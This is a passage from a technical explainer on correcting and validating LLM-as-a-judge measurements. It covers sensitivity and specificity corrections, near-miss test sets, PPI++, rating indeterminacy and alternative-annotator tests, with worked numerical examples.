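If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate what share of labels truly match. To measure these error rates, they need a *calibration set*, a sample of pairs on which people have decided the correct verdict. They use it to calculate the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of true matches that the judge accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of non-matches that it rejects. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

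Let $\theta$ be the true match rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the true matches and a share $1-q_0$ of the rest, so the observed match rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for $\theta$, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - (1-q_0)}{q_1 - (1-q_0)}$$

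Suppose the judge accepts 56% of a labeller's labels, its sensitivity is 0.95 and its false-positive rate is 0.15. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.56 - 0.15}{0.95 - 0.15} = 0.51$$

So about 51% of the labels truly match. Out of 1,000 labels, the judge would accept about 487 of the 512 true matches and 73 of the 488 non-matches, which adds up to the observed 560.

The corrected rate is less certain than the observed one, because the two error rates are also estimates. If they come from 100 matches and 100 non-matches, the margin of error for the 51% is about six percentage points, twice the margin for the uncorrected 56%. The false-positive rate contributes the most uncertainty in this example, so extra non-matches would help more than extra matches. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to decide how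 many examples of each kind to collect.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a task much like label matching. GPT-5.4 judged whether texts from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With these error rates, the correction would lower an observed similarity rate of 10% to about 8%. An observed rate of 3% would give a negative estimate, because false positives alone could produce a rate that high.

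The correction can fail in other ways. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when sensitivity is barely higher than the false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that looks for failures in transaction agents, describes a case where the judge reported no failures. With no false positives, the formula gives zero whatever the sensitivity is, so it can't show how many failures the judge missed. The study also warns against mixing units of analysis. For example, a sensitivity measured on whole labels would not be valid for verdicts on their individual parts.

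### Why near misses need their own test

Meng and colleagues' judge gave an untrained labeller a score near zero, so it rejects most irrelevant text. That is not evidence that it would reject "cellos" when the reference is "violins". To reject a near miss, the judge may have to detect a single difference, whereas unrelated text differs from the reference in every respect.

In Lee and colleagues' tests with the original, correct references, Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to science questions with 92.7% accuracy when the wrong answers were random ones of the same type, and 84.7% when they were plausible ones written by GPT-5. Right answers made up half of each test. If the judge accepted those equally often in both tests, it accepted wrong answers 16 percentage points more often when they were plausible. GPT-5 did not show this weakness as a judge.

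A false-positive rate is therefore an average over different kinds of wrong label. Suppose a judge accepts 57% of near misses and 1% of unrelated labels. If a quarter of a labeller's wrong labels are near misses, the false-positive rate is

$$0.25 \times 0.57 + 0.75 \times 0.01 = 0.15$$

as in the earlier example. For a second labeller, three quarters of the wrong labels are near misses, which raises the rate to 0.43. If the judge accepts 56% of both labellers' labels, the corrected match rate is 51% for the first and only 25% for the second. Applying the first labeller's error rates to the second would double the estimate of its match rate. And if researchers had calibrated the judge on unrelated labels alone, the corrected rate for both would have been 59%, higher than the observed 56%.

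*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls the assumption behind such reuse *judge invariance*. The assumption is risky here because better labellers may well make fewer absurd mistakes, which would make near misses a larger share of their errors.

A good validation set has two parts. The first tests the judge on each relation separately. For the reference "violins", it could contain these labels:

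| Relation | Label | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "fiddles" | Yes |
| Broader | "string instruments" | Depends on the rule |
| Narrower | "baroque violins" | Depends on the rule |
| Near miss | "cellos" | No |
| Associated | "concert halls" | Depends on the rule |
| Negated | "instruments other than violins" | No |
| Partly wrong | "violins and tax forms" | No |
| Unrelated | "snow" | No |

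1. Researchers draw the references from the test they want to validate, because some subjects have closer near misses than others.
2. They write one label of each kind for every reference. Neighbouring concepts in a taxonomy can supply near misses, and so can the mistakes of real labellers. *From Input to Output* describes an SAE feature for adding things, such as "append", whose final description excludes "extra" and "supplementary". Either word would make a good near miss.
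3. Several people decide the correct verdicts under the same rule as the judge, without seeing its answers.
4. The researchers report the judge's acceptance rate for each row. With 100 near misses, an acceptance rate of 15% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Even if the judge accepts none of them, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

The error rates from this part should not be used directly in the correction formula, because the researchers chose how many near misses to include. The second part of the set is therefore a random sample of each labeller's real output, in which near misses are as common as in practice.

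That sample also permits a simpler correction, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes under the name PPI++. It starts with the match rate according to people and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rates on the full output and on the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{cal} + \lambda\,(p_{test} - p_{cal})$$

Suppose people accept 50% of 200 sampled labels, while the judge accepts 58% of the sample and 56% of the full output. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 48%. In practice, researchers choose $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The method doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every labeller, because the sample comes from the labeller under test.

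### When people disagree about the correct verdict

These corrections assume that each pair has one correct verdict, but people may reasonably disagree about whether "string instruments" matches "violins", especially if the rule is vague.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that the way raters are questioned affects which judge looks best. The usual method is forced choice, in which raters have to answer yes or no even if both seem reasonable. Suppose ten people consider both answers reasonable for the label "string instruments", but all choose no when they have to pick one. A judge that answers yes then disagrees with all ten, although they all would have accepted that answer.

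*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set, instead of making them pick one. For yes/no questions, a "maybe" option is equivalent if raters use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In simulations, judges chosen using one rating per item with a "maybe" option were as good as those chosen using three forced-choice ratings. The final version of the paper covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

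Another approach compares the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and tests whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least about as well as that person does. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the annotators. The test requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in crowd studies.

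*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test needs at least three human ratings per item, but different people can rate different items.

1. The program draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks the same number of human ratings for each, such as three.
2. It computes the agreement among these ratings, $R_h$, usually with Krippendorff's alpha.
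3. It replaces one randomly chosen rating per item with the judge's and computes the agreement again, $R_m$.
4. It adds a margin $\varepsilon$ to the difference $R_m - R_h$.
5. It repeats these steps many times. The judge passes if the result of step 4 is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

The margin allows a small loss of agreement:

$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - R_h)$$

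Here $k$ is the number of ratings per item and $k_c$ is the number for which the researchers set the constant $c$. With the default $c = 0.1$ and $k = k_c$, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If agreement among people is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so agreement with the judge included must stay above 0.56. With more ratings per item, the margin shrinks because replacing one rating matters less.

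Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35.3%) passed. With the best of five prompting methods for each judge, 95 (47.3%) passed, though trying several prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion for the judge to preserve.

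A judge can pass this test and still accept every near miss. Suppose a validation set has 45 matches, 45 unrelated labels and 10 near misses. Each person makes random mistakes on 11% of the pairs, while the judge's only mistake is to accept all ten near misses. Alpha is then about 0.61 between two people and about 0.62 between the judge and a person. With enough items in these proportions, the judge would pass because it makes mistakes no more often than people do, even though all of its mistakes are on near misses. Researchers therefore also need the judge's acceptance rate for near misses.
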